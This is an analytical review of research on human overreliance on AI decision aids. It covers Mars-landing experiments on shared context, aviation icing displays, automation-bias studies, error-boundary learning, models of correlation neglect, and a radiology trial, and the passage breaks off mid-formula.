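In phase 1, agreeing with the AI meant being correct. Before seeing the AI's verdict, control participants gave the same answer as the AI on 60–85% of landings, and context participants did so on 80–95%. The difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The authors call this measure "final shared situation awareness", which is confusing because participants gave these answers before the verdict appeared.

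The advantage disappeared once participants had seen the perfect AI's verdict. Final accuracy averaged about 90% at every level of context. An F of 0.08 is far below what chance alone usually produces, so the three averages must have been almost identical. There is no sign of a benefit, though the test can't rule out a small one. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, control participants were right on about seven landings out of ten before the verdict and nine after it. Participants with context were right on almost nine at first and stayed at about that level.

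All participants with the perfect AI would have scored 100% by accepting every recommendation. They rejected correct advice about once in ten landings, which is understandable because nobody had told them the AI was perfect and they got no feedback after practice.

The authors also report that final scores varied less between people as context increased, which they take to mean that more participants succeeded, but they do not test the difference in spread. An employer might well value more consistent operators even if the average score stayed the same.

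Control participants were far more likely to change their minds to match the AI. In the 2022 paper, Srivastava and colleagues call this a tendency to over-rely on the AI, but the AI made no wrong recommendations in phase 1. By 2023 they had conceded that the switching "may be seen as positive behavior", yet in their discussion they still cite it as evidence that context protects against overreliance. Their worry is reasonable, since someone who defers to a correct recommendation without understanding it may also defer to a wrong one, but testing this requires an AI that makes mistakes.

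The same figures may also show a small drawback of giving people context. Using the midpoints again, control participants disagreed with the AI on about 27% of landings initially and 10% at the end, so seeing the AI's verdict resolved more than half of their disagreements. Context participants started at about 12% and also ended at 10%, so they resolved only around a fifth. The AI was always right, so every remaining disagreement was an error. People who have studied the conditions and committed to a view may be harder to correct. Or the context may already have resolved the easy disagreements, leaving the difficult landings and the most stubborn participants. The midpoints are too crude to show which explanation is right.

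### Phase 2: an AI that fails in certain weather

Total agreement is a poor measure in phase 2 because a rise in agreement with correct advice and a fall in agreement with wrong advice would partly cancel out. Initial agreement was slightly lower with context (55–70%) than without it (60–75%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). The difference in final agreement across all ten landings was also not significant (p = 0.08).

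Because of the cancelling, these two results are only weak evidence against a benefit from context, and no evidence for one. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless conclude that context calibrated the team's shared awareness, because initial agreement drifted towards their ideal of 60%. That drift is well within what chance could produce.

On landings where the AI was wrong, people's final agreement with it fell towards 40% as they got more context, a clear effect (F = 8.1, p = 0.0006). On landings where it was right, agreement rose towards 100%, though the authors report no separate test of that rise. So people with context were not simply rejecting more advice regardless of whether it was right.

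This result comes from a subset of the data, analysed after the overall test had failed to reach significance. That would be a serious objection if the subset were arbitrary, but overreliance can only occur on landings where the AI is wrong, so those are the landings to test. The result also remains significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The preprint's six tables of tests on participants' decisions contain 30 effects, and multiplying the p-value of 0.0006 by 30 gives 0.018.

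Participants given the context still accepted 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations, or about 1.6 of the four on average, even though they had seen the weather in which the AI fails. The authors acknowledge that context reduces but does not remove a bias towards agreeing with the AI.

Srivastava and Feigh's 2024 follow-up reuses the earlier data to test whether context made final decisions in phase 2 more accurate, which the preprint does not test. They report average accuracy of about 70% without context and about 80% with it, a significant difference.

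If context participants accepted 40% of wrong recommendations, their 80% accuracy implies that they accepted about 93% of correct ones. If control participants accepted correct recommendations no more often than that, their 70% accuracy implies that they accepted at most about 65% of wrong ones. At that upper limit, the extra landing would have come entirely from rejecting one more wrong recommendation out of four. Below it, some of the gain would have come from accepting more correct recommendations.

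Both groups did better than the AI's 60%, but phase 1 participants had already matched or exceeded that figure before seeing the AI's verdict. Control participants were right on 60–85% of landings at that point, and context participants on 80–95%. The final decisions of people with the imperfect AI were no more accurate than these initial judgments. If the landings in the two phases were about equally hard, the gain in phase 2 may come mostly from better judgment of landings rather than better use of the AI, and the AI could have contributed nothing. This comparison is loose because phase 1 participants could learn from a run of correct verdicts. A group that judged the landings without any AI would have given a firmer answer, but neither phase included one.

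### Which conclusions the tests support

Srivastava and colleagues conclude in the preprint that context improves team performance "regardless of the accuracy of that partner". The 2024 accuracy test supports this for the imperfect AI. For the perfect AI, it holds only for the judgments people made before they saw the recommendation, but team performance normally means the final decision. The discussion in the 2022 paper attributes better team performance to context, while the conclusion reports "no significant improvement in the final team performance".

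Initial agreement with the AI increased in the first experiment, but Srivastava and Feigh write in 2024 that the experiment showed increased agreement between the AI and the participant's final decision. Someone who read only the later paper would think that context had improved final decisions even with a perfect AI.

The claim that context reduces overreliance has the best support, which comes from the phase 2 landings where the AI was wrong. The switching in phase 1 provides no further evidence for this claim.

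The claim about trust has much weaker support. According to the abstracts of both the preprint and *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, context calibrated people's trust in the AI. Participants rated the AI's capabilities from -3 to 3 after the ten landings. Context did not affect the ratings in phase 1. In phase 2, the ratings fell slightly as context increased, but a fall of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). According to the preprint's own discussion, the presence of context does not affect trust. The phase 1 ratings also do not support the 2022 prediction that context would improve trust.

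Srivastava and Feigh may mean that people's behaviour was better calibrated, since participants with context relied on the AI less when it was wrong. That is true, but it restates the overreliance result, so it should not count as a separate benefit. The trust ratings give little sign of calibration. Srivastava and Feigh report that average trust in the 60% AI stayed close to 1, on the positive side of the scale, with and without context.

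According to the journal abstract, participants could also "pinpoint the limitations and boundaries" of the AI's capabilities. They did separate good recommendations from bad ones to some extent, but none of the measures described in the preprint tested whether they could name the weather in which the AI failed. Their choices don't show whether they had found this boundary, since a participant could abort because a storm looked dangerous, without having learned that the AI misjudges storms. Participants received no feedback after practice, so they had to infer the AI's mistakes from their own judgment of the landing.

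The preprint introduces the idea as a way to structure the order in which people see the context and the AI's decision, whereas the journal abstract emphasizes giving people the information that the AI uses. The journal's description fits the experiments better. No group saw the context after the AI's decision, so the results cannot show whether the order matters.

Marking the charts had no significant effect on initial agreement in phase 1 (p = 0.09) or phase 2 (p = 0.12), and the authors conclude that they cannot call it useful overall. Since marking six charts is also work, this makes it less likely that context worked just by keeping people busy. However, in the later, larger data set of 2024, the table of accuracy results shows a significant effect of marking (p = 0.014), although in the accompanying text the authors mention only the effect of the context and explanation conditions and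 call everything else non-significant.

### What else the context groups received

The context groups differed from the others in more than the context they saw, which makes it harder to say what helped them. Everyone who saw the conditions also had to judge whether they were safe. This extra judgment may have slowed people down or made them think more critically, and no group saw the conditions without making it. The researchers also tailored the training videos to each version of the task. Someone who has just learned how dust affects a landing may look at a trajectory chart differently, even without a storm map.

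A more serious problem is that the context groups saw the AI's reading of the conditions, which was always correct, after giving their own. These participants could see whether they had understood the conditions, a form of feedback on every landing that the control group did not receive. The AI's reading may also have revealed part of the answer, because the conditions determined the trajectory charts and learning that they were risky was a strong hint to abort. The "initial" agreement of 80–95% in phase 1 therefore came from people who had already received some advice from the AI. Some of the improvement could be deference to that advice rather than better awareness.

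In phase 2, the reading could have exposed the AI's errors directly. Srivastava and colleagues write that the errors were "all risky", which probably means that the AI recommended landings it should have rejected. Suppose a storm covers the landing site. The participant judges the conditions risky, and the screen shows that the AI did too. A minute later, the AI recommends "execute". The participant can notice the contradiction without understanding the storm map. A control participant sees only the "execute" recommendation. Real recommenders don't usually provide a separate, infallible assessment of the conditions, so part of the benefit might not carry over to them.

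Adding more groups to the experiment could separate these explanations. One group could see the three screens and go straight to the charts, and another could judge the conditions without seeing the AI's reading. If agreement with wrong recommendations fell just as much in the first group, the information itself would explain the drop.

### Limits of the errors, the sample and the measures

The researchers designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them, and they list this among the study's limitations. The choice makes sense for a first test, because context can't help people catch an error that doesn't show in the displayed data. But a working system's errors may be subtle or come from faulty readings, so the fall in overreliance is closer to a best case than to an estimate for such a system.

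If all the errors were wrongly approved landings, the experiments also did not test the opposite mistake, in which the AI aborts a landing that would have been safe. People who have just looked at pictures of dust storms may become more willing to abort, and with this set of errors, that added caution would look like good judgment. The rise in agreement with correct advice suggests that caution does not fully explain the results, but that rise is a trend that was not tested separately.

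The samples are large enough for the main comparison but too small for comparing individual cells. Assuming the same 15-point spread between people as earlier, 30 controls and 60 people with context are enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. With 15 people in each of the six cells, a difference between two cells would have to be about 16 points to be detected. The slides nevertheless include a finding at this level of detail, that interacting with either the conditions or the charts improves performance while interacting with both weakens it. The phase 1 tests for such a combined effect were far from significant (p = 0.52 for initial and 0.97 for final agreement).

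The phases also used separate samples. In the 2022 paper, the imperfect AI was still planned for future versions of the experiment, so the two groups of 90 people took part at different times. Random assignment within each phase makes the groups with different context levels comparable, but people were not randomly assigned to the perfect or the imperfect AI, so part of the difference between those two phases could come from who happened to sign up.

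The researchers inferred awareness from performance because they mostly did not measure it directly. They could check the responses of participants who answered questions about the conditions or marked the charts, but they had no measure of awareness for participants who did neither.

Srivastava and colleagues list other limits, including a simple task and novice participants who worked with the AI only briefly. They note in the 2022 paper that a real mission planner would have relevant training and experience. Srivastava and Feigh add that all the work was in a single domain. Participants with context also reported more effort and mental demand. In a later experiment by the group, the results held up when the display was more or less abstract.

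The authors suggest that trust ratings moved so little because the exposure was short. Ten landings without feedback gave participants little basis for judging the AI, and they had to spot its four mistakes in phase 2 unaided. In a longer study with feedback, context might change trust. Equally, control participants might discover the failures from the outcomes, and the two groups might converge.

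## How seeing the AI's inputs can expose its errors

In phase 2 of the Mars experiments, people who had seen the weather accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations. The most likely explanation is that they compared each recommendation with what they expected. For example, an operator who sees on the storm map that a large storm is heading for the landing site would expect the AI to recommend "abort". If the AI recommends "go" instead, the mismatch gives the operator a reason to look again before deciding.

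### What the comparison needs

Seeing the AI's inputs can help an operator spot an error only if those inputs are relevant to it. For example, if the AI misjudges a storm, the operator won't find the mistake by studying a display of satellite positions.

The operator also needs the skill to work out from the inputs what the answer should be. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, ran experiments with lay users on simple tasks and found that they were especially prone to overreliance when the decision was hard and after repeated use of the AI. People are least able to say what the answer should be when a decision is hard, which is also when they most want help.

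Reading the inputs takes time, so it is practical for a Mars commander with no deadline but not for a pilot in a stall. The operator should also form the expectation before seeing the recommendation, because someone who already knows that the AI recommended "go" may find reasons to think the storm is harmless.

A mismatch is a reason to check, not a reason to overrule the AI. Suppose there are two options, the operator is right with probability q, the AI is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so:

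P(AI wrong | disagreement) = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r]

If the operator is right 80% of the time and the AI 60%, the AI is wrong in 0.32 / 0.44, or 73%, of mismatches. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that share falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%, and more than two thirds of the mismatches are the operator's mistakes. An operator who vetoed every surprising recommendation from the better AI would do worse than one who ignored the map. A mismatch helps when the operator goes back to the map and the charts to find out who is wrong.

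### Where the error starts

Even a skilled operator with plenty of time can catch an error this way only if the error leads the operator and the AI to different answers. Whether that happens depends on where the error starts.

Suppose first that the storm map is accurate but the AI underestimates the storm's speed and recommends "go". The AI has misprocessed sound inputs. Shared context should work best in this case, because the operator can read the same map correctly. The errors in phase 2 were of this type.

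Now suppose a fault in the map's coordinates puts the storm 300 kilometres west of its true position. As with an outdated map, the operator and the AI both read the map correctly and agree on a wrong "go", and the operator may take the agreement as confirmation. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a model around this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They call it correlation neglect, meaning that people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though both rest on shared evidence.

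The operator can sometimes detect a wrong input, but not from the map alone, because this takes a second reading or some information about where the data came from. For example, the operator might notice that the storm has apparently moved against the wind since the last map, or that the map's timestamp is old.

Finally, suppose that the map and the AI's reading of it are both right, but the probe has a damaged parachute and the AI has no data on parachutes. It recommends "go" because the weather is fine. The operator, who sees the same weather, agrees. Only other information, such as a technician's report, can prevent this failure. Medicine has many such gaps. For example, a doctor may know that a patient is not taking the prescribed drugs when the electronic record does not show it. Amin and colleagues describe a similar error, in which the AI omits important facts about a patient and the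 physician trusts it over their own assessment.

Seeing the inputs can still help a little here. An experienced operator may notice that the inputs include nothing about the parachute and ask someone. A novice probably won't, since that requires knowing what the inputs should include.

A designer could estimate the value of a context display in advance by sorting a system's past failures in this way. If 70 out of 100 failures came from bad sensor data, showing operators the same data would do little to prevent most of them, and a second sensor would be a better purchase.

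### Status displays and command displays

Aviation researchers studied a related choice long before the Mars experiments. A status display describes the situation and leaves the decision to the person, while a command display recommends an action. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two in an aircraft identification task and found that wrong information did the least harm to people who received only status information.

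The best-known test involved ice on aircraft. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and one had a command display recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced physical symptoms of icing, such as shaking in the airframe or controls. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice and four no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

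Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than the group with no aid, and the loss was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, but it doesn't separate the two displays. If 70% of the aided cases had accurate information, aided pilots would have stalled about 39% of the time overall, more often than pilots with no aid.

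This study supports shared context less directly than it may seem to, because the status display showed the system's diagnosis rather than the raw data. When the diagnosis was wrong, the status group received false information about the aircraft. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong diagnosis does less damage than a wrong instruction. It also shows that access to the raw data was often not enough to prevent errors, since pilots in all three groups could feel the aircraft's vibrations and many still followed the aid when the vibrations contradicted it.

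Later results are mixed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a 2007 study of command-and-control decisions by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman that agrees with the icing result. In that study, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best decision. Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment does not agree. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated process with either no aid or one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed what to do, and the last also carried out the repair once the student confirmed. Students followed all three aids uncritically to a similar extent, so leaving the choice of action to them did not reduce uncritical reliance.

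A 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite. People whose aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only gave advice. Manzey and colleagues caution that the groups worked under different time pressure, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Still, the result suggests that how people use the available information may matter more than how many steps the machine takes over.

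### Data that people could check but did not

Bahner and colleagues ran two studies in 2008, each with 24 participants, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. To verify the diagnosis, participants had to open the relevant readings themselves. In a later version of the task, used by Manzey and colleagues, a mouse click showed a reading for ten seconds, and two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis for most faults.

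At some point the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. In the study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of participants (5 people) followed it, and in the study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% (18 people) did. Most of those who followed it had not verified it properly, though a minority had checked everything they needed to. The evidence was available to those who had not verified the diagnosis properly, but they did not look at it and so never compared it with the diagnosis.

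People check an aid more carefully after they have seen it fail, but perhaps only the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had some participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and followed wrong ones just as often.

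However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own analysis, affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The two findings are compatible if training on failures reduces the bias without removing it.

Manzey and colleagues suggest, based on their second experiment, that people follow wrong advice for three reasons. Some do not gather all the relevant information. Others gather it, see that it contradicts the aid and discount it. Others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, which the researchers call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The Mars task addressed the first problem by opening every trial with the context screens. Participants also had to state whether conditions were safe, which is hard to do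 without taking in at least some of the weather. A display that only makes the storm map available does neither, so it could help much less than the context screens did in the Mars experiments.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's recommendation should also stop the recommendation from influencing how they read the evidence. People rely heavily on the first piece of information they receive, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

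In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) writes that his own group's experiments on explanations made it almost impossible for participants to reason independently. The more than 1,500 participants saw the AI's answer before they attempted the question. Their own accounts suggest that the effect depended on the task. When they judged whether a review was positive or negative, they most often used the AI's answer as a starting point. On questions from a law school admission test, they more often worked out an answer and then used the AI's to check it.

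As a remedy, Bansal suggests showing the AI's answer only after the person has given one. He notes that Green and Chen tested such methods in 2019 and found them effective, although the teams did not reach complementary performance. The delay also loses some of the speed gained by using the AI.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied how 32 professional pilots decided on diversions, which are landings somewhere other than planned. They compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots assess the situation as it develops instead of starting from a finished answer. Continuous support allowed pilots to reason forward from the situation to a decision and to think more about factors beyond the system's limits. Pilots also decided faster when continuous support was combined with recommendations.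 But their forward reasoning was easily disrupted. In the thesis that includes this study, Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the process.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of judging before rather than after seeing the AI's advice when people can also see its inputs. Continuous support differs from a recommendation in much more than timing, and the Mars experiments used only one order. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same storm map and vary only whether "go" appears before or after they commit to a judgment. Without such a result, having people judge first seems a sensible precaution, but its benefit is hard to quantify.

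### Learning where the AI fails

An operator who works with the same AI for long enough might also learn a rule, such as "it fails when dust lies over the site", and no longer need to puzzle over each landing separately. Srivastava and colleagues made their AI's errors predictable partly to see whether people would learn such a rule.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this kind of learning. It defines the error boundary as a function f that takes a case x and the AI's output h(x) and returns true if the output is correct and false otherwise. The person's mental model is a function m that estimates the same value from x′, the features the person can see. The person over-relies on the AI when m returns true and f returns false, and under-relies on it when the mismatch is reversed.

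To study how people acquire m, the researchers built a game in which players could earn money only by learning the boundary. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk watched objects pass along an assembly line. An AI judged whether each object was defective, and the workers decided whether to accept its verdict. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. The defects followed a random rule, so knowing about the objects didn't help. Workers saw the result after every choice.

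The AI was wrong about all small circles, and one worker learned this gradually. The worker first learned to reject the AI's verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After another mistake on a red one, the worker finally realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of this worker's mistakes came in the first 45 of 100 rounds.

The researchers varied how simple the boundary was. Workers earned more when the AI failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less as the number of visible features rose from two to seven, because there were more possible rules to consider.

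The researchers also varied how consistent the boundary was. Workers still improved with practice when the AI was always right outside the failure region but failed only 85% or 70% of the time inside it. When it failed 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it, the share of correct choices stayed close to 50% throughout.

That last result may exaggerate the difficulty. Outside the failure region, accepting the verdict of an AI that was right 85% of the time earned a worker an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per round, and pressing "compute" earned nothing, so workers had little reason to learn to trust the AI there. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. This may also have excluded some who tried and failed, which would make workers look better at learning than they were.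 Even so, the basic finding that simple and consistent failures are easier to learn is hard to doubt. Researchers have done little to extend it, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes comparisons of different error patterns as rare.

The 2019 results give reasons both for and against showing people more of the AI's inputs. Bansal and colleagues note that an error boundary can look inconsistent just because the person cannot see a feature that the AI uses. If the AI fails when a storm is large and the sun is low, but the operator sees only the storms, its failures in large storms will seem random. If the display also showed the sun's position, the operator could learn the rule. But each added input unrelated to the failures makes the rule harder to find.

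Unlike the assembly-line workers, the Mars participants had only their own judgment to check the AI against after practice. A person's own mistakes can make a consistent AI look inconsistent. If an AI always fails in dust and never in clear weather, an operator who judges 80% of landings correctly in both conditions will think the AI is wrong 80% of the time in dust and, because of the operator's own mistakes, 20% of the time in clear weather. That pattern is close to the condition in which the assembly-line workers hardly improved.

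It therefore seems unlikely that many Mars participants learned the AI's error boundary during the scored landings, though they may have learned part of it during practice. They more probably caught errors one at a time. Srivastava and colleagues computed each person's agreement over all ten landings, so their results do not show whether people caught more errors towards the end, as we would expect if they were learning a rule. Comparing early with late failures in the same data would be an easy way to test this.

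Designers can tell people where an AI tends to fail instead of leaving them to discover it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test how an AI performs on different subgroups of cases and tell users what they find. Telling the operator that the AI is "often wrong when dust covers the site" would prevent many bad landings, but the operator would still need the storm map to see where the dust is.

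A learned rule also goes out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues point out that an update can make an AI more accurate but still hurt the team's performance, by introducing errors in cases where users have learned to trust the AI. After an update, an operator who judges each landing from the map has less to unlearn than one who has memorised "reject it in dust". The operator who relies on the rule may keep rejecting good advice after the developers have fixed the problem, and may miss a new failure in clear weather.

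## Shared information compared with information only the human has

A designer can better inform the operator by adding shared or exclusive context. The storm map that the AI used is shared context. A technician's report of a damaged parachute is exclusive context if the AI never received it. If the AI reads the weather perfectly, the map gives the team no new information, but the report is still useful.

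### What advice is worth to someone who already knows something

Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal S, written v(S), as the most that it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss. It equals the expected loss from the best possible decision without any information minus the expected loss from the best possible decision with S. If every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is the error rate.

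Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator who knows nothing about today's landing does best by always aborting and is wrong 40% of the time. The best use of the operator's own information, H, cuts the error rate to 20%, so v(H) = 0.20. The best use of the AI's advice, A, without H would cut it to 15%, so v(A) = 0.25. The best use of both cuts it to 12%, so v(A,H) = 0.28. The marginal value of the advice is what it adds for someone who already has H:

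v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H) = 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08

The AI's advice is worth 0.25 by itself but only 0.08 to this operator, because the operator already knows much of what it conveys. A buyer who tests only the AI would therefore learn little about how much it will help a particular team.

The marginal value of advice can also exceed its value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. After two flags it is 83%. Neither flag alone would change the decision, so each has almost no value without the other. By contrast, an AI that summarises an X-ray could help a novice a good deal but hardly help an expert who has already read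 the X-ray.

These values assume that people use information perfectly. Amin and colleagues also show that, for squared error and some other common measures of loss, the benefit a real person gets from advice is its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the advice does harm. Leaving aside the time it takes, seeing more information could never hurt someone who used it perfectly. So anyone who argues that shared context harms decisions has to identify a mistake people make with it.

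### Counting the same readings twice

Suppose an operator and an AI both estimate the density of the atmosphere above the landing site from instrument readings. The readings have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, so the average of n readings has a variance of 1/n. The operator has four readings and the AI has four others, so each one's average has a variance of 1/4. The average of their two estimates is the average of all eight readings, which has a variance of 1/8.

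If the operator also sees the AI's four readings, they can average all eight and reach 1/8 without advice. The AI's answer is the average of four readings the operator has already used, so it adds nothing and the operator should ignore it.

An operator who commits correlation neglect treats the AI's answer as fresh evidence, as if there were twelve readings, and gives a weight of 8/12 to their own average and 4/12 to the AI's. Each of the AI's readings then counts twice, with a weight of 2/12, while each of the operator's original readings has a weight of 1/12. The variance is 4 × (2/12)² + 4 × (1/12)² = 20/144, or about 0.139. The operator will also be overconfident, because they assume the variance of twelve separate readings, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

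The typical size of the error (its standard deviation) is only about 5% larger than with eight readings counted once. But the operator studied four more readings and gained nothing from them, since the advice alone would have reduced the variance to 0.125.

Shared readings become valuable if the AI handles its inputs badly. Suppose the AI's software adds its own error, also with a variance of 1, to the average of its four readings. The operator doesn't know this and weights the advice as if it were sound.

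| What the operator uses | Variance if the AI is sound | Variance if the AI is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Own 4 readings, no advice | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Own 4 readings and the advice | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Own 4 readings and the AI's 4, no advice | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Own 4 readings, the AI's 4 and the advice counted as fresh | 0.139 | 0.250 |
| 8 readings that the AI lacks, and the advice | 0.083 | 0.194 |

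With a faulty AI, an operator who has only four readings does worse with the advice than without it. Giving the operator the AI's readings as well cuts the variance from 0.375 to 0.250 even if the operator counts the advice as new evidence, and to 0.125 if the operator ignores the advice. So shared context helps when the AI misuses its inputs, but not when it uses them perfectly. The Mars experiments fit this pattern, since context made no difference to final decisions when the AI was always right.

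In the last row, the operator's four extra readings are ones that the AI lacks. The result is better than with shared readings and the same advice, whether or not the AI is sound. But shared readings make a fault easier to find, which the table doesn't show. An operator with the AI's four readings can average them and compare the average with the AI's answer, and any difference is the AI's own error. An operator with eight separate readings would expect some difference from the AI even if both were working properly, so a single disagreement would prove little.

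Real operators can't recompute a trajectory as easily as they can recompute an average. The storm map gives them only a rough idea of what the AI's output should have been, so their check on the AI is weaker than in this example.

### How much overlap is too much

Information overlap is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. Amin and colleagues write it λ. It is 0 when the operator and the AI have separate readings and 1 when the operator has all of the AI's. For cases in between, they derive the expected squared error of a person who neglects correlation:

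Loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Precision, written τ, is 1 divided by the variance. T is the sum of the AI's precision τ_A, the human's precision and the precision of the prior knowledge anyone would have. The first term is what the loss would be if all the AI's information were new, and the second is the loss added by overlap. In the readings example there is no prior knowledge, so T = 8 + 4 = 12 and the loss is 1/12 + 8/144, which is again 20/144.

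The model has three regimes. When overlap is below one half, advice always helps, even though the person double-counts some of it. At intermediate overlap, weak advice does harm and only a more precise AI helps. At high overlap, the person with advice never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap depends on how the person's own information compares with prior knowledge. If both have a precision of 1, it lies at 0.75. The formulas then give these results, with the AI's precision measured relative to the person's:

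| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with advice does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI's precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | AI's precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | AI's precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

In every row, the AI alone eventually does best because the person keeps double-counting shared information, however good the AI becomes. Amin and colleagues therefore call automation inevitable if AI improves and people don't learn to use it better. That conclusion also depends on the person and the AI sharing some information.

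They also argue that overlap is fairly stable within a field, because a better AI uses more of the data available to it but the proportion that people already know stays about the same. But they note that overlap can change if people shift their attention, which a display of the AI's inputs is meant to make them do. The display raises the overlap and also makes the person's own judgment more precise, so a higher overlap does not by itself mean a worse decision.

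They nevertheless recommend that designers train AIs to predict what people miss, which conflicts with sharing context. Guo and colleagues found some support for this recommendation in the online experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. People gained more from an AI whose predictions contained more information that was missing from their own decisions.

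The AI in the model always averages its data correctly, so it never makes an error, such as misreading a storm, that the person could catch. The model therefore includes the harm from double-counting but leaves out the main expected benefit of shared context. It is most informative about a highly reliable AI.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The most detailed test of what people do with information that an AI lacks comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Every radiologist saw the chest X-rays. A 2×2 design varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The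 AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The X-ray was therefore shared information in all four conditions, and the history, when shown, was information only the radiologist had.

A patient's history can resolve ambiguity in a medical image. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

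Most of the radiologists (159) diagnosed 60 patients each, a different 15 in each condition. Another 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing a patient again so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 diagnosed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers could compare a radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI to study how the predictions changed them.

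The radiologists stated the probability that each abnormality was present. The researchers compared their answers with a standard set by five experienced chest radiologists, who saw the X-ray and the history. An abnormality counted as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50%. If a radiologist gives 30% to something that the standard counts as absent, the error is 0.30. The main analysis covers two broad types of abnormality, and the average errors were as follows:

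| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 0.221 |

The history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The AI changed it by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own judgments would have been even more accurate.

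The interaction was 0.001, with a standard error of 0.005. The history helped about as much with the AI as without it, and there is no sign that it helped radiologists use the AI better. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the AI cancelled the benefit of the history or doubled it.

The measured benefit of the history depends on the standard used to judge the radiologists. The five experts who set the original standard had read the history, so a radiologist who read it might move closer to them just because they had all seen the same notes. Agarwal and colleagues also built a standard from the answers of participants who saw only the X-ray, and against that standard the benefit disappears (+0.003, standard error 0.004). But this second standard is biased against the history, because it leaves out anything that only the history reveals. The effect also shrinks to −0.004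 and is no longer significant when the analysis covers only the cases on which the five experts gave a clear verdict. The history plausibly helps, since doctors collect histories for a reason, but this experiment is modest evidence that it does. Firmer evidence would require knowing what was actually wrong with the patients, and most chest conditions have no definitive test.

### Why good predictions did not help

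When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to those predictions. This improved their answers when the AI confidently predicted no abnormality and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. The two effects cancelled out on average.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

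New log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own judgment)

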